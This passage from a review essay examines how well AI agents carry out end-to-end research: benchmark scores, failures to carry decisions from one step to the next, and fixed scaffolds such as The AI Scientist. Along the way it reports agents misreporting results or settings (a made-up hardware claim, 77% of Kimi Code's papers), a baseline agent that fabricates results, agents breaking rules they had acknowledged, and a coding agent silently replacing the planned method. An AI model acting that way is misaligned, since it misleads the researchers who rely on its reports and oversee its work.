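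That run was on a method for explaining which parts of a time series a model's prediction depends on. On one of the two main measures, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the best older method and 0.463 for the paper's own human-designed method. On the other measure it scored 0.525, below both the older method (0.573) and the paper's (0.602). The reported improvement of 11.5% over the older method is the average of a 31% gain on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second. The agent also did better than the paper's method on this average.

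The agent was also unreliable on the other tasks. In one, a model has to learn new categories of images without forgetting earlier ones. The agent's three attempts averaged about 31% accuracy, and the best reached 80%. The best older method, whose code the agent had been given, reached 87%. The agent would look much closer to human researchers if it were judged by its best attempt on each task rather than its typical one.

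Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but most of the runs made no further progress. They also tried telling the agent the main idea of the missing method. This helped on the materials science text-processing task, but the agent still didn't beat the older methods. On a reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the idea and implemented it, but the part that should have generated training data never produced any. It scored 71, compared with about 4,100 in the original paper.

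Two commercial scaffolds with newer models and twice the time and money completed more of the sub-tasks. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed 62.6%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 completed 43.2%. Neither matched the original authors on the main sub-task of any of the five tasks, so an agent can get much better at producing valid results without producing a better method.

### High execution scores and few new ideas

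In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens within a run. In June and July 2026, they tested seven models, three times each, on 36 tasks in which an agent improves a program that already works. For example, the agent might train a better model or make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the result compares with the starting program and an expert's solution. These tasks have no full completion rate because they have no checklist.

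Li and colleagues also calculated three scores from the record of each run. *Solution framing* is high if the agent finds a good solution early. *Execution* is high if the agent's changes run and give correct output, but errors along the way lower it. *Feedback control* is high if the agent keeps its best result and recovers from changes that make things worse.

| Score | Range across seven models | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
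|---|---|---|---|
| Final result | 0.50–0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Solution framing | 0.47–0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Execution | 0.88–0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Feedback control | 0.77–0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

All seven models had execution scores near the top of the scale, with little difference between them. Their final results were much lower and further apart, because a change can run perfectly and still not improve anything.

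Framing has the lowest scores, but this does not establish that it is the bottleneck. Li and colleagues calculate the framing score from the agent's best result up to different points in the run, so it is partly an earlier measurement of the final result. An agent with good ideas would also get a low framing score if it failed to make them work. A more useful comparison is between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose final results are almost the same although one is better at execution and the other at feedback control. This is consistent with the additive model, but two AI models are too few to establish that strengths in one skill make up for weaknesses in another.

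The models' weak point also varied with the kind of task. When they wrote code for graphics chips, they had their lowest average scores for framing (0.37) and execution (0.85), but kept the improvements they found. When they developed machine learning models, nearly all their changes ran (0.985), but they had their lowest score for feedback control (0.74). An average over all 36 tasks or a single score for "coding" would hide this difference.

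The widest gap was between working solutions and new ones. Li and colleagues took the best of three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them by originality. People reviewed the solutions it had labelled as novel approaches and agreed with the label for three. The true number could be a little higher, because nobody reviewed the solutions in other categories in the same way. The tasks rewarded better scores rather than new ideas, so an agent had no reason to try something original if a known technique worked. The result shows what agents do when asked to optimize a program, but it is weaker evidence of what they could invent if asked.

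### How people might score under the same rules

People might not do much better than these low completion rates, because a task counts as complete only if every item is met, and even careful work can miss one. Someone who meets 95% of items, with each miss independent of the others, would complete about half of tasks with 13 items and about a quarter of those with 28. If the checker wrongly rejected 2% of correct items, even flawless work would pass only about 77% of the 13-item tasks.

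The best way to answer this would be to have human researchers attempt the same tasks, scored under the same rule. According to Garikaparthi and colleagues, AstaBench has no human baseline. EXP-Bench uses the original researchers' work as its answer key, so that work would get full marks by definition. Another researcher might choose a different but equally sound design and lose marks for it. Kon and colleagues counted additions that were not in the key, such as an extra image model in the experiment, as errors.

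The test conditions would have lowered people's scores too. In EXP-Bench, each agent had at most 40 minutes per task, which is very little time to rebuild and run an experiment from a conference paper. In the medication task, a person without access to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 would have failed the same items as Qiushi Engine. Another of Qiushi Engine's tasks described FactCC, an existing tool, as extracting facts from text. The agent found that FactCC judges whether a sentence agrees with a document, and built its program accordingly. The checker marked the item as missing, probably because the program didn't fit the description, and a careful researcher could have lost the item in the same way.

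But the objection explains only part of the gap. Optional items on the AstaBench checklists don't count towards the score, and human annotators checked that each required item was necessary for a valid investigation. The annotators may have been too strict about some items, such as a measurement of computational efficiency, but the items that Qiushi Engine missed most often are important. Without repeated runs, a small difference between two methods may be only noise, so a report could look complete without showing whether the new method was better.

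A strict rule doesn't always produce rates near zero either. GPT-6.1-Sol reached 66% on *ARE-bench* with checklists longer than AstaBench's, although the tasks were single steps, not whole projects. Long checklists also can't explain the results of *ResearchGym*, where success on the main sub-task meant beating one existing method. The score of 26.5% there was low even with credit for each part.

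People had already beaten the older methods in all five *ResearchGym* tasks, because Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that had won recognition at conferences. Other researchers may have tried the same problems and failed, and those who succeeded were not limited to 12 hours. The agent's one success in 15 runs is clearly a poor record, but the right comparison is with the share of attempts that succeed when capable researchers start with the same code and have the same time. That share is probably well below 100%.

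## Integration: carrying decisions and evidence from one research step to the next

Suppose the student hands the data-selection project to an agent that is good at each research step separately. While designing the experiment, the agent decides to train both models for the same number of training steps, so that any difference between them comes from the data. Later, one of the training runs crashes. The agent fixes the bug but restarts the run with fewer training steps to save time. It calculates the difference in accuracy correctly and describes it clearly. The design, repair, analysis and writing might each pass a separate test, but the comparison is no longer fair because the difference could come from the shorter training run instead of the data.

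The agent has failed at integration, which means keeping decisions, constraints and evidence consistent from one research step to the next. Integration has four parts:

1. passing the right information on, such as which files to keep for testing
2. honouring earlier decisions, even when nobody repeats them
3. noticing when a later result undermines an earlier choice
4. deciding whether to go back and change that choice, which may mean throwing away finished work

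Most component tests can't measure integration well, because they begin with a fresh task and inputs that someone else has prepared. If integration is a separate ability, an agent could have perfect component scores and still fail most of its projects. The additive, multiplicative and weakest-link models would then all overestimate end-to-end research ability.

### Earlier decisions in real projects

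*ARE-bench* measures the second part most directly. Lin and colleagues recruited researchers who had used AI agents in their own projects, and built the tasks from records of those sessions. For each task, they chose one of the researcher's requests and restored the project's files as they were at that moment, including failed attempts and outdated drafts. Projects averaged about 41 files. The agent receives the files, the request, and a summary, drawn from about ten earlier requests, of the decisions that still apply. It has to work out what those decisions mean for the current job, but doesn't have to remember the conversation.

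Each of the seven models attempted all 75 tasks three times. The checklists contain 1,173 items. The last two columns of the table give the share of runs that met every completeness item and the share that met every correctness item.

| Model | Item pass rate (%) | Full completion rate (%) | All completeness items (%) | All correctness items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 93 | 66 | 83 | 71 |
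| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 | 57 | 88 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89 | 40 | 83 | 47 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85 | 38 | 79 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87 | 31 | 80 | 39 |
| Kimi-K3 | 85 | 28 | 76 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80 | 26 | 72 | 31 |

The agents usually delivered everything the researcher had asked for, but some of it was often wrong. To find out why, Lin and colleagues sorted the checklist items by where each requirement came from. Some came from the current request or from general professional standards. Others came from earlier decisions or from the project's own papers, code and settings. They then scored the same deliveries with and without the inherited requirements, and highlighted three models that did equally well without them:

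| Model | Current request and general standards (%) | With inherited requirements added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69 | 32 |
| Kimi-K3 | 70 | 28 |

The scores fall partly because a longer list of requirements gives an agent more chances to miss one. But all three models faced the same additional requirements, so the length of the list can't explain why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ended up 12 points ahead of Kimi-K3. The two models did equally well on the current request, but of the runs that met all the requirements in the first group, 42% of DeepSeek's and 59% of Kimi's broke at least one inherited requirement.

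One project was an attempt to reproduce CylindFormer, which matches photographs to three-dimensional scenes. Training had started, but one of the error measures it was meant to reduce stayed at zero, and each training step took about 28 seconds. The researcher asked the agent to repair the training and continue it, while keeping to the original paper's method. In both of the runs that Lin and colleagues compare, the agent got training going again, the error measure was no longer zero, and the model was changing. One run met all 20 checklist items, while the other met 16.

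In the second run, the agent had changed the method in four places. For example, the paper's training objective pushes the features of non-matching patches apart until the distance between them is about 1.4. The agent replaced the distance with its square but kept the 1.4, so the objective now aimed for a distance of only about 1.2. It also merged two tests for patch overlap, one in the image and one in the scene, into a single ratio. A coding test that checked only whether training had resumed would have passed both repairs. Nobody compared the final accuracy of the two versions, so the altered method might work just as well, but its results would no longer show whether the paper's method works.

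### An open question and six days to answer it

A request in *ARE-bench* is a single step, and the researcher has already made most of the decisions. To test agents on whole projects, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

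The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the input to a tabular model has shifted away from the data the model was prepared for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model usage, and a separate compute budget.

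They did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They nevertheless rejected both papers, and one reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

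| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | Tested ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and presented weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered criticism of the design by adding caveats |
| Poor backtracking | In one run, gave up six approaches within 14 hours and kept the same direction for the rest of the six days |
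| Poor awareness of resources | Spent less than half the model budget, and in one case stopped seven hours early with a paper that its own reviewer had just rejected |
| Instruction drift | Acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then broke them |

Only some of these are failures of integration, such as instruction drift, where the agent departs from earlier decisions, and poor backtracking, where it doesn't return to earlier steps when it should. The first two failures listed have more to do with judgment and ideas, and a sufficiently open-ended test of experiment design might also reveal them. The study therefore shows that the agents' good engineering wasn't enough, but not that agents with good component skills failed only because they couldn't combine them.

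In the logs, noticing a problem can be told apart from going back. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human authors, such as the hand-picked data. The main agent responded by narrowing its claims. It could also have started a fresh agent with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but it rarely did. The reviews were imperfect too. They listed serious objections among many minor ones and mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

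The set-up may have discouraged backtracking. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure, which could have pushed them towards writing up negative results. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues add that some members of their own team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit, which may have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs.

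Most of the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mainly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Both models are older than the two leading models on *ARE-bench*, so newer agents may do better.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

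Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested how agents respond to altered evidence. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, each with a dataset and a known answer. They made versions of each dataset in which the evidence for that answer was missing or supported a different one. An agent that relies on the data should change or qualify its answer in the first case and give the new answer in the second.

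Agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers were both correct and responsive to the two kinds of change. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noted that the gene was missing from the dataset but chose it anyway because it had ruled out the other options.

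The agents could analyse the altered data. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Apparently, what the models already knew about the genes had been competing with the data. This could be a serious weakness in research, where an important result may contradict what everyone expected. The questions may exaggerate it, though, because their fixed options made it easy to answer by elimination.

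Other studies have found similar behavior in the records of longer runs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that agents collected evidence and then ignored it in 68% of runs, and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. The second figure is hard to interpret, since an agent has nothing to revise if no evidence refutes its hypotheses. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. It updated them when a protocol required it to, so a lack of prompting may be part of the problem. But *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes agents with no time limit and up to five retries on open scientific problems, and they still listed known shortcomings as limitations instead of changing their method.

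An agent that decides to go back must also be able to restore the earlier state of the work. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 68 data analyses of about 33 requests each. For example, one request in an analysis of Netflix's markets concerns the current top markets but requires the scores they had before the analyst introduced a penalty. The user decides when to go back, and the agent only has to carry out that decision. The best of five models answered 48% of requests correctly. Average accuracy fell by nearly 47 points from the first tenth of an analysis to the last. It was also lower for requests to return to an earlier state than for requests to update the current one.

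This decline reflects more than integration. Later requests depend on more of the earlier results, so one ordinary early mistake can spoil many answers. Xu and colleagues attribute 52–69% of failures to the length of the analysis, but that share includes both mistakes that spread and cases where the agent used the wrong version of a result.

### Training on parts and training on wholes

Researchers had already found a similar problem in much simpler tasks. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models questions that required combining two facts. The models often answered both parts correctly but got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap, measured as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers both parts correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it again on newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose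 Functions?* (2025). They might ask a model who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, when John Boyne was born, and when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born.

Among the Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o, which had to answer immediately, and 18% for o4-mini, a model from the same period that could reason first. Writing down the author's name before looking for the birth year splits a difficult question into two easy ones. A research agent can also write down its intermediate results, so these figures are weak evidence of how often it would fail to combine them.

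He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used small programming exercises to test whether training on separate skills also teaches a model to combine them. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practised sequences in which each operation started from the result of the last. Practice on single operations improved those operations but helped little with sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Practice on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations.

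The difference was largest when a model had to work on several branches and then merge the results. All the models were almost perfect at the single operations, but those trained only on single operations scored nearly zero on longer merging tasks. This resembles an agent with excellent component scores that can't complete a project, although the models were small and the tasks were unrelated to research.

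He and colleagues also prove how much a component score can guarantee about a whole project. Suppose an agent makes errors on a share ε of single-step test questions, and a project has T steps. If the test contains the same mix of situations as the project, the chance of failing the project is at most Tε. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is 20%. But if one kind of situation makes up 1% of the test and 10% of the project's steps, all of the agent's errors could be in that situation, and it would then fail most projects. If the test never includes a situation, such as having to combine two earlier results, even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the agent can handle it.

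Models can learn to combine skills if their training includes combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a small model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. *h1* (2025) reports that training on chains of short problems also helped with harder tasks that needed many steps. It is less clear whether models need some combined examples. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately could rarely use them together, and in *Select and Improve* (2026), practice on longer chains helped only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models solved 60–70% of programming tasks that combined skills in ways they hadn't practised. It suggests that this is because programs can often be combined by joining separate modules, whereas mathematics may require a new line of reasoning.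 If so, writing code may be one of the easiest parts of research to build from separate skills.

### Whether integration is a separate ability

A project's need for integration depends on how its steps are connected. This makes it difficult to treat integration as one more overlooked component that evaluators could measure once and add to the multiplicative model as another factor. Seven stages form 21 pairs, any of which might have to agree, and sixty tasks form 1,770. He and colleagues also found that merging branches was harder than following a chain, even when the single operations were easy. An integration score from short, simple projects would therefore probably be too high for long, complicated ones.

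Another possible explanation, and certainly part of the problem, is that agents lose earlier information or can't handle so much text at once. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, used a scaffold that divides a long task so that each call to the model involves only a short, familiar piece. Models trained with this scaffold on short tasks could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long, so software outside the model can supply some of the integration.

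But forgetting can't explain everything. The agents in *ARE-bench* could see a summary of the earlier decisions and still broke some of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B also processed similar amounts of text at their peak, about 105,000 and 108,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but completed 57% and 26% of the tasks. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more directly by giving agents sets of linked tasks, such as buying products that had to be compatible with earlier purchases. Agents with nearly perfect scores on tests of recalling past conversations did poorly on these tasks. Remembering a fact is evidently easier than recognizing that it matters for the next decision, although the shopping and planning tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

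Finally, integration might just be general ability, since models that are better at one skill tend to be better at the others. The evidence against this is suggestive but not strong. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 did equally well on the current request but not on inherited requirements. Kimi-K3 also ranked third of the seven models on code and last on writing, so a single ability can't account for all the scores. Zhang and Li found that ranking agents by how well they followed the evidence gave a very different order from ranking them by accuracy. Each of these comparisons involves only a few models, and Lin and colleagues chose their three models because their first scores were similar.

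A better experiment would give the same agents the same research projects under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Separate steps | Each step on its own, with correct inputs and all relevant decisions stated |
| With reminders | The steps in sequence, using the agent's own earlier results, with all relevant decisions repeated at each step |
| Without reminders | The same sequence, with the decisions recorded only in the project's files |
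| With a contradiction | The same as without reminders, but a result halfway through shows that an earlier choice was wrong |

If reminders removed most of the failures, the main problem would be memory or finding the right file. If agents did well until the contradiction appeared, the problem would be noticing it or going back to earlier steps, and a reader could tell which from the logs. If, even with reminders, agents did worse than their success rates on the separate steps predict, they would be passing information on badly, or their failures would be linked in some other way.

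Testing the other two explanations would require many agents. If their component scores fully predicted how much each agent's performance dropped between conditions, integration would add nothing to general ability. If they didn't, but an agent's drop on one set of projects predicted its drop on another, integration would behave like another component skill.

Nobody seems to have run this whole experiment on research projects, but some studies have run parts of it. He and colleagues compared separate and connected steps in their programming exercises, and Zhang and Li introduced contradictory evidence within a single analysis. Xu and colleagues removed reminders of earlier definitions from their requests, so scoring the same agents with the reminders put back would easily measure the effect of memory. Lin and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effects of the earlier decisions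 from those of the project's files.

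## Fixed workflows that do the integrating for the model

Whoever builds an agent's scaffold can do some of the integration in advance. In the student's data-selection project, the agent spoiled the comparison by restarting one training run with fewer steps. A scaffold could prevent this by keeping the number of steps in a settings file that the agent can't edit. The comparison would then stay fair even if the agent forgot why the number of steps mattered.

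Builders can do the integrating for the model in four main ways. With a fixed order of stages, the model never has to decide what kind of work comes next. A code template gives it a working experiment, so it only has to change the part under study. Hand-off documents carry the hypothesis, plan and results from stage to stage. Rules can determine when a stage ends and whether the project moves on or goes back.

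### The AI Scientist with a template

The company Sakana AI worked with several universities to develop The AI Scientist, a system for turning a research topic into a finished machine learning paper. The first version appeared in 2024 and the second in 2025. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers the two ways of running the system.

In the older mode, a person first writes a template, a small program that trains a standard model on standard data and measures the result. One template trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare, for example. The system then follows a fixed order:

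1. The model proposes ideas for changing the program, searches the literature, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. It plans up to five experiments and carries them out one after another by editing the template. If a run crashes, the model sees the error message and can try again up to four times.
3. It records the results and its observations in a journal.
4. It writes the paper section by section from the journal and the plots.

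The person who wrote the template has already done much of the integration. The template fixes the data, the measure of success and the format of the results. The prompt includes the results of the unmodified program, so the model doesn't have to set up its own baseline. Every run starts with the same command, and the model may not add settings to it.

But a template covers only what its writer foresaw. The developers found that the system struggled to keep comparisons fair when a change made the trained model larger or slower. In one paper, the model wrote that the runs had used V100 chips, although they had used H100s and it had no information about the hardware. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system with a different starting point, an existing paper to improve on. Its developers generated about ten ideas to get one success per paper, and people rejected some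 ideas before testing.

### The AI Scientist without a template

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) criticizes the first version's experiments as short-sighted and drops the templates. The model now writes the first program itself, and the scaffold takes it through four stages:

| Stage | Purpose | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Get a simple version working | A program runs without errors |
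| Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training is stable and the program runs on at least two datasets |
| Research agenda | Test the main idea | The budget runs out |
| Ablation studies | Find out what each part contributes | The budget runs out |

The appendix of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives a different rule, under which the program must beat a baseline to leave the second stage. Within each stage, the system tries many versions of the program in a tree search, and a language model picks the best one to start the next stage. A structured file carries the hypothesis, the task and the measures of success from the idea stage to the experiments. The writing stage gets an AI-written summary of the journal.

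These stages also specify part of what a good experiment needs. The scaffold includes repeated runs with different random seeds and a stage for ablations, both of which Qiushi Engine often left out of its AstaBench projects. When a model looks for the biggest problem in an experiment, it is instructed not to criticize a lack of statistical rigor, because a later step handles that. Repeated runs in the finished paper are therefore not evidence that the model would have thought to do them.

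The listed rules only move a project forward through the stages. None returns it to the idea stage when the results undermine the hypothesis, so the scaffold does little to correct the poor backtracking that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

The developers submitted three papers from this mode to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, which accepted about 70% of submissions. One paper got an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short. The developers judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

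People had helped with the successful paper by picking one of 25 ideas, one of eight attempts at the experiments, and one of 24 drafts. The developers point out that the system would have produced the same paper without this selection, along with many others. But when people chose among the attempts, they checked whether the experiments fitted the hypothesis and the code fitted the idea. Those are integration checks, and without them the system would have needed another way to find the one paper worth submitting.

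Even these checks missed serious problems. When the developers examined the code behind the successful paper, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The paper's description could also mislead readers about which part of the network the method acted on. The workshop's reviewers recommended acceptance without mentioning either problem in their reviews.

### What six agents lost between stages

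Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, relied more on hand-off documents. They wanted to see how far models could get with few tools and little scaffolding. They divided each project among six agents, which generated an idea, turned it into testable hypotheses, planned the experiments, evaluated the output, revised the project if necessary, and outlined the paper. Each agent could read and write files in a shared folder. Claude Code, a general coding agent, wrote the programs and the paper.

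Three of the four projects failed, and in all three the finished program differed from the plan. One was supposed to combine a planner that searches through possible futures with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code treated this slowness as an error and replaced the search, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard method.

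The second project was meant to improve on Dreamer, a method that learns from its own actions. The plan wrongly assumed that Dreamer could learn from a fixed set of data. Claude Code then rebuilt Dreamer in different software and accidentally gave it rewards of zero, so part of it had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below published results, but the agents still tested the hypothesis against it. In the third project, on cooperation between unfamiliar partners in a card game, Claude Code kept returning to an outdated software library despite instructions to use another. It produced only a rough skeleton of the method.

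The plans were still in the shared folder, but across the projects the coding agent often made up its own settings instead of looking up the planned ones. Trehan and Chopra added a settings file and mentioned it in every task's prompt, which helped but didn't solve the problem. In the fourth project, the writing agent relied on the most recent files and neglected the original idea, and its draft read like a list of experiments with no reason behind them. As with the summaries in *ARE-bench*, access to earlier decisions didn't ensure that the models followed them.

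The fourth project succeeded, partly because the pipeline could change a project's direction after poor results. The project first tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, by measuring how much the model's answers varied in meaning. This method missed 85–98% of the jailbreaks, so the revision agent turned the project into a study of why the method fails. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 submissions.

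This success is weak evidence for the pipeline as a whole. Trehan and Chopra chose the project because it looked easiest to carry out, and it needed data analysis rather than a complicated new model. They also took part in two rounds of editing and had to point out meaningless output that the agents had missed. Because they changed the pipeline between attempts without testing the changes separately, they couldn't tell which ones had helped.

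### General agents with short instructions

If a detailed workflow mostly hinders the work, general coding agents might do better organizing it themselves. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three such agents in a light scaffold called ResearchArena. In each run, an agent received one of 13 areas of computer science and had to find an idea, run experiments, write a paper and improve its own work. Each agent made three attempts per area, for a total of 117 papers.

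The scaffold still kept the stages in a fixed order and required a proposal, a summary of the idea and an experiment plan, each in a set format. The agents also got short guidelines on what makes a good idea or a rigorous experiment, but they decided what to investigate and how.

None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. Two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its code and results, and found large differences between the agents:

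| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned per project | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Projects that didn't match their plan or paper (%) | 18 | 21 | 33 |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence (%) | 26 | 41 | 82 |
| Papers that misreported results or settings (%) | 31 | 5 | 77 |

All three agents knew how much time and hardware they had when they wrote their plans. Codex planned the fewest experiments, yet in about a fifth of its projects it still left something out or otherwise departed from the plan. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and carried them out least reliably. Since the instructions were the same, these differences must come from the agents, although each agent is a model in its maker's own scaffold.

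The AI Scientist's papers also fell short of main-conference standards. Its one success met a lower standard after people had selected it from many drafts, while Zhang and colleagues counted every paper. The comparison therefore doesn't show that light guidance works worse than The AI Scientist's stages.

### The same model in different scaffolds

To separate the effect of a workflow from that of the model, an evaluator has to run the same model in several scaffolds. Bragg and colleagues did this on AstaBench. ReAct, a general scaffold, adds little to the basic agent loop. Smolagents Coder is another general scaffold, while Asta Panda was built for end-to-end research. The table shows the average item pass rate on the two sets of projects:

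| Scaffold | Model | E2E-Bench (%) | E2E-Bench-Hard (%) | Cost per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-4.1 | 19.3 | 14.8 | $0.14 |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.5 | 38.9 | $0.84 |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 30.0 | 42.1 | $0.58 |
| Smolagents Coder | GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 30.0 | $1.96 |
| Smolagents Coder | Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2 | 35.8 | $1.51 |
| Smolagents Coder | GPT-5 | 62.8 | 30.3 | $0.23 |
| Asta Panda | GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 39.3 | $9.32 |
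| Asta Panda | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5 | 68.2 | $14.49 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, Asta Panda scored 18 points higher than ReAct on the easier projects and 29 points higher on the hard ones. Both differences are well outside the margins of error, which range from about 4 to 12 points. But Asta Panda also had its own tools and cost 17 times as much per hard task, so the gain may come partly from more computation rather than better organization.

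The extra structure mainly helped Asta Panda earn partial credit, since it still completed almost none of the projects with Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4.1, it did no better on the easier projects than Faker, the agent that fabricates its results and scored 39.2% with the same model.

The best scaffold also depends on the task. With GPT-5, Smolagents Coder scored 33 points higher than ReAct on the easier projects and 12 points lower on the hard ones, though the 12-point difference could be due to chance.

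### Whose ability a score reflects

On the hard projects, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 in ReAct raised the item pass rate by 24 points. Keeping GPT-4.1 and replacing ReAct with Asta Panda also raised it by about 24 points. Making both changes raised it by 53 points, to 68%. That score greatly overestimates what Claude Sonnet 4 can do in a simple loop, and it also overestimates what Asta Panda can do with GPT-4.1.

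Some failures depend on both the model and the scaffold. The AI Scientist tested one template with four models, each starting from 51 ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 37 papers and GPT-4o only 16. GPT-4o had trouble with LaTeX, the typesetting language that the scaffold required. DeepSeek Coder often failed to write its changes in a form that the scaffold's editing program could read. The template-free mode uses different models for ideas, code, images and reviews, so its results don't measure any single model.

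An end-to-end success with a fixed workflow can therefore show that the designer integrated the steps well, not that the model can integrate them. This hardly matters to a laboratory that wants more projects of the kind the workflow was built for, and human researchers also rely on templates, protocols and supervisors. But it does matter for predicting how an agent would do on a new kind of project, because somebody may have to redesign the workflow first. An agent that writes its own settings file at the start of an unfamiliar project and follows it to the end has done the integration itself.

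An evaluator could estimate the designer's share by running the same model in a plain loop and in the workflow, on familiar projects and on projects the designer hadn't anticipated. If the workflow's advantage disappeared on the unfamiliar projects, it probably came from decisions that suited only the familiar ones. The evaluator should also report every choice people made during the runs, because selecting one draft out of 24 can make a system look much more reliable than it is.

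### Whether better models still need workflows

A workflow that helps one model may be unnecessary for a better one, or even hold it back. A fixed order of steps can stop a model from following up an unexpected result, and a summary between stages can leave out details the model needs. In Trehan and Chopra's card-game project, the agent had to put the entire implementation in one file, and they attribute some of the simplifications it made to this rule.

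Some evidence from ResearchArena favors simpler scaffolds. An automated reviewer given only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10 and those from FARS, a heavily engineered commercial pipeline, 5.06. ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each and FARS's about $1,040. However, the two systems used different models, and the automated reviewer didn't measure quality well. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, whereas human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher.

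Bragg and colleagues compared scaffolds more directly. On SUPER-Expert, which tests whether agents can set up and run the code from published papers, GPT-5 scored 41% in ReAct but less than 25% in Asta Code, a scaffold built for such work. They also report that several specialized agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while ReAct improved. They suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for loops like ReAct, and that specialized workflows may become less valuable if this continues. Some of the declines, such as a fall from 31.1% to 29.6% in data analysis, are too small to distinguish from chance.

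If better models need less help, a workflow's advantage over ReAct should shrink as models improve. Bragg and colleagues' results on two literature tasks allow a comparison:

| Task | Model | Specialized scaffold (%) | ReAct (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering research questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | 52.8 | 34.9 |
| Answering research questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
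| Answering research questions | GPT-5 | 85.9 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| Building tables that compare papers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.4 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| Building tables that compare papers | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 11.7 |
| Building tables that compare papers | GPT-5 | 42.6 | 29.4 | 13.2 |

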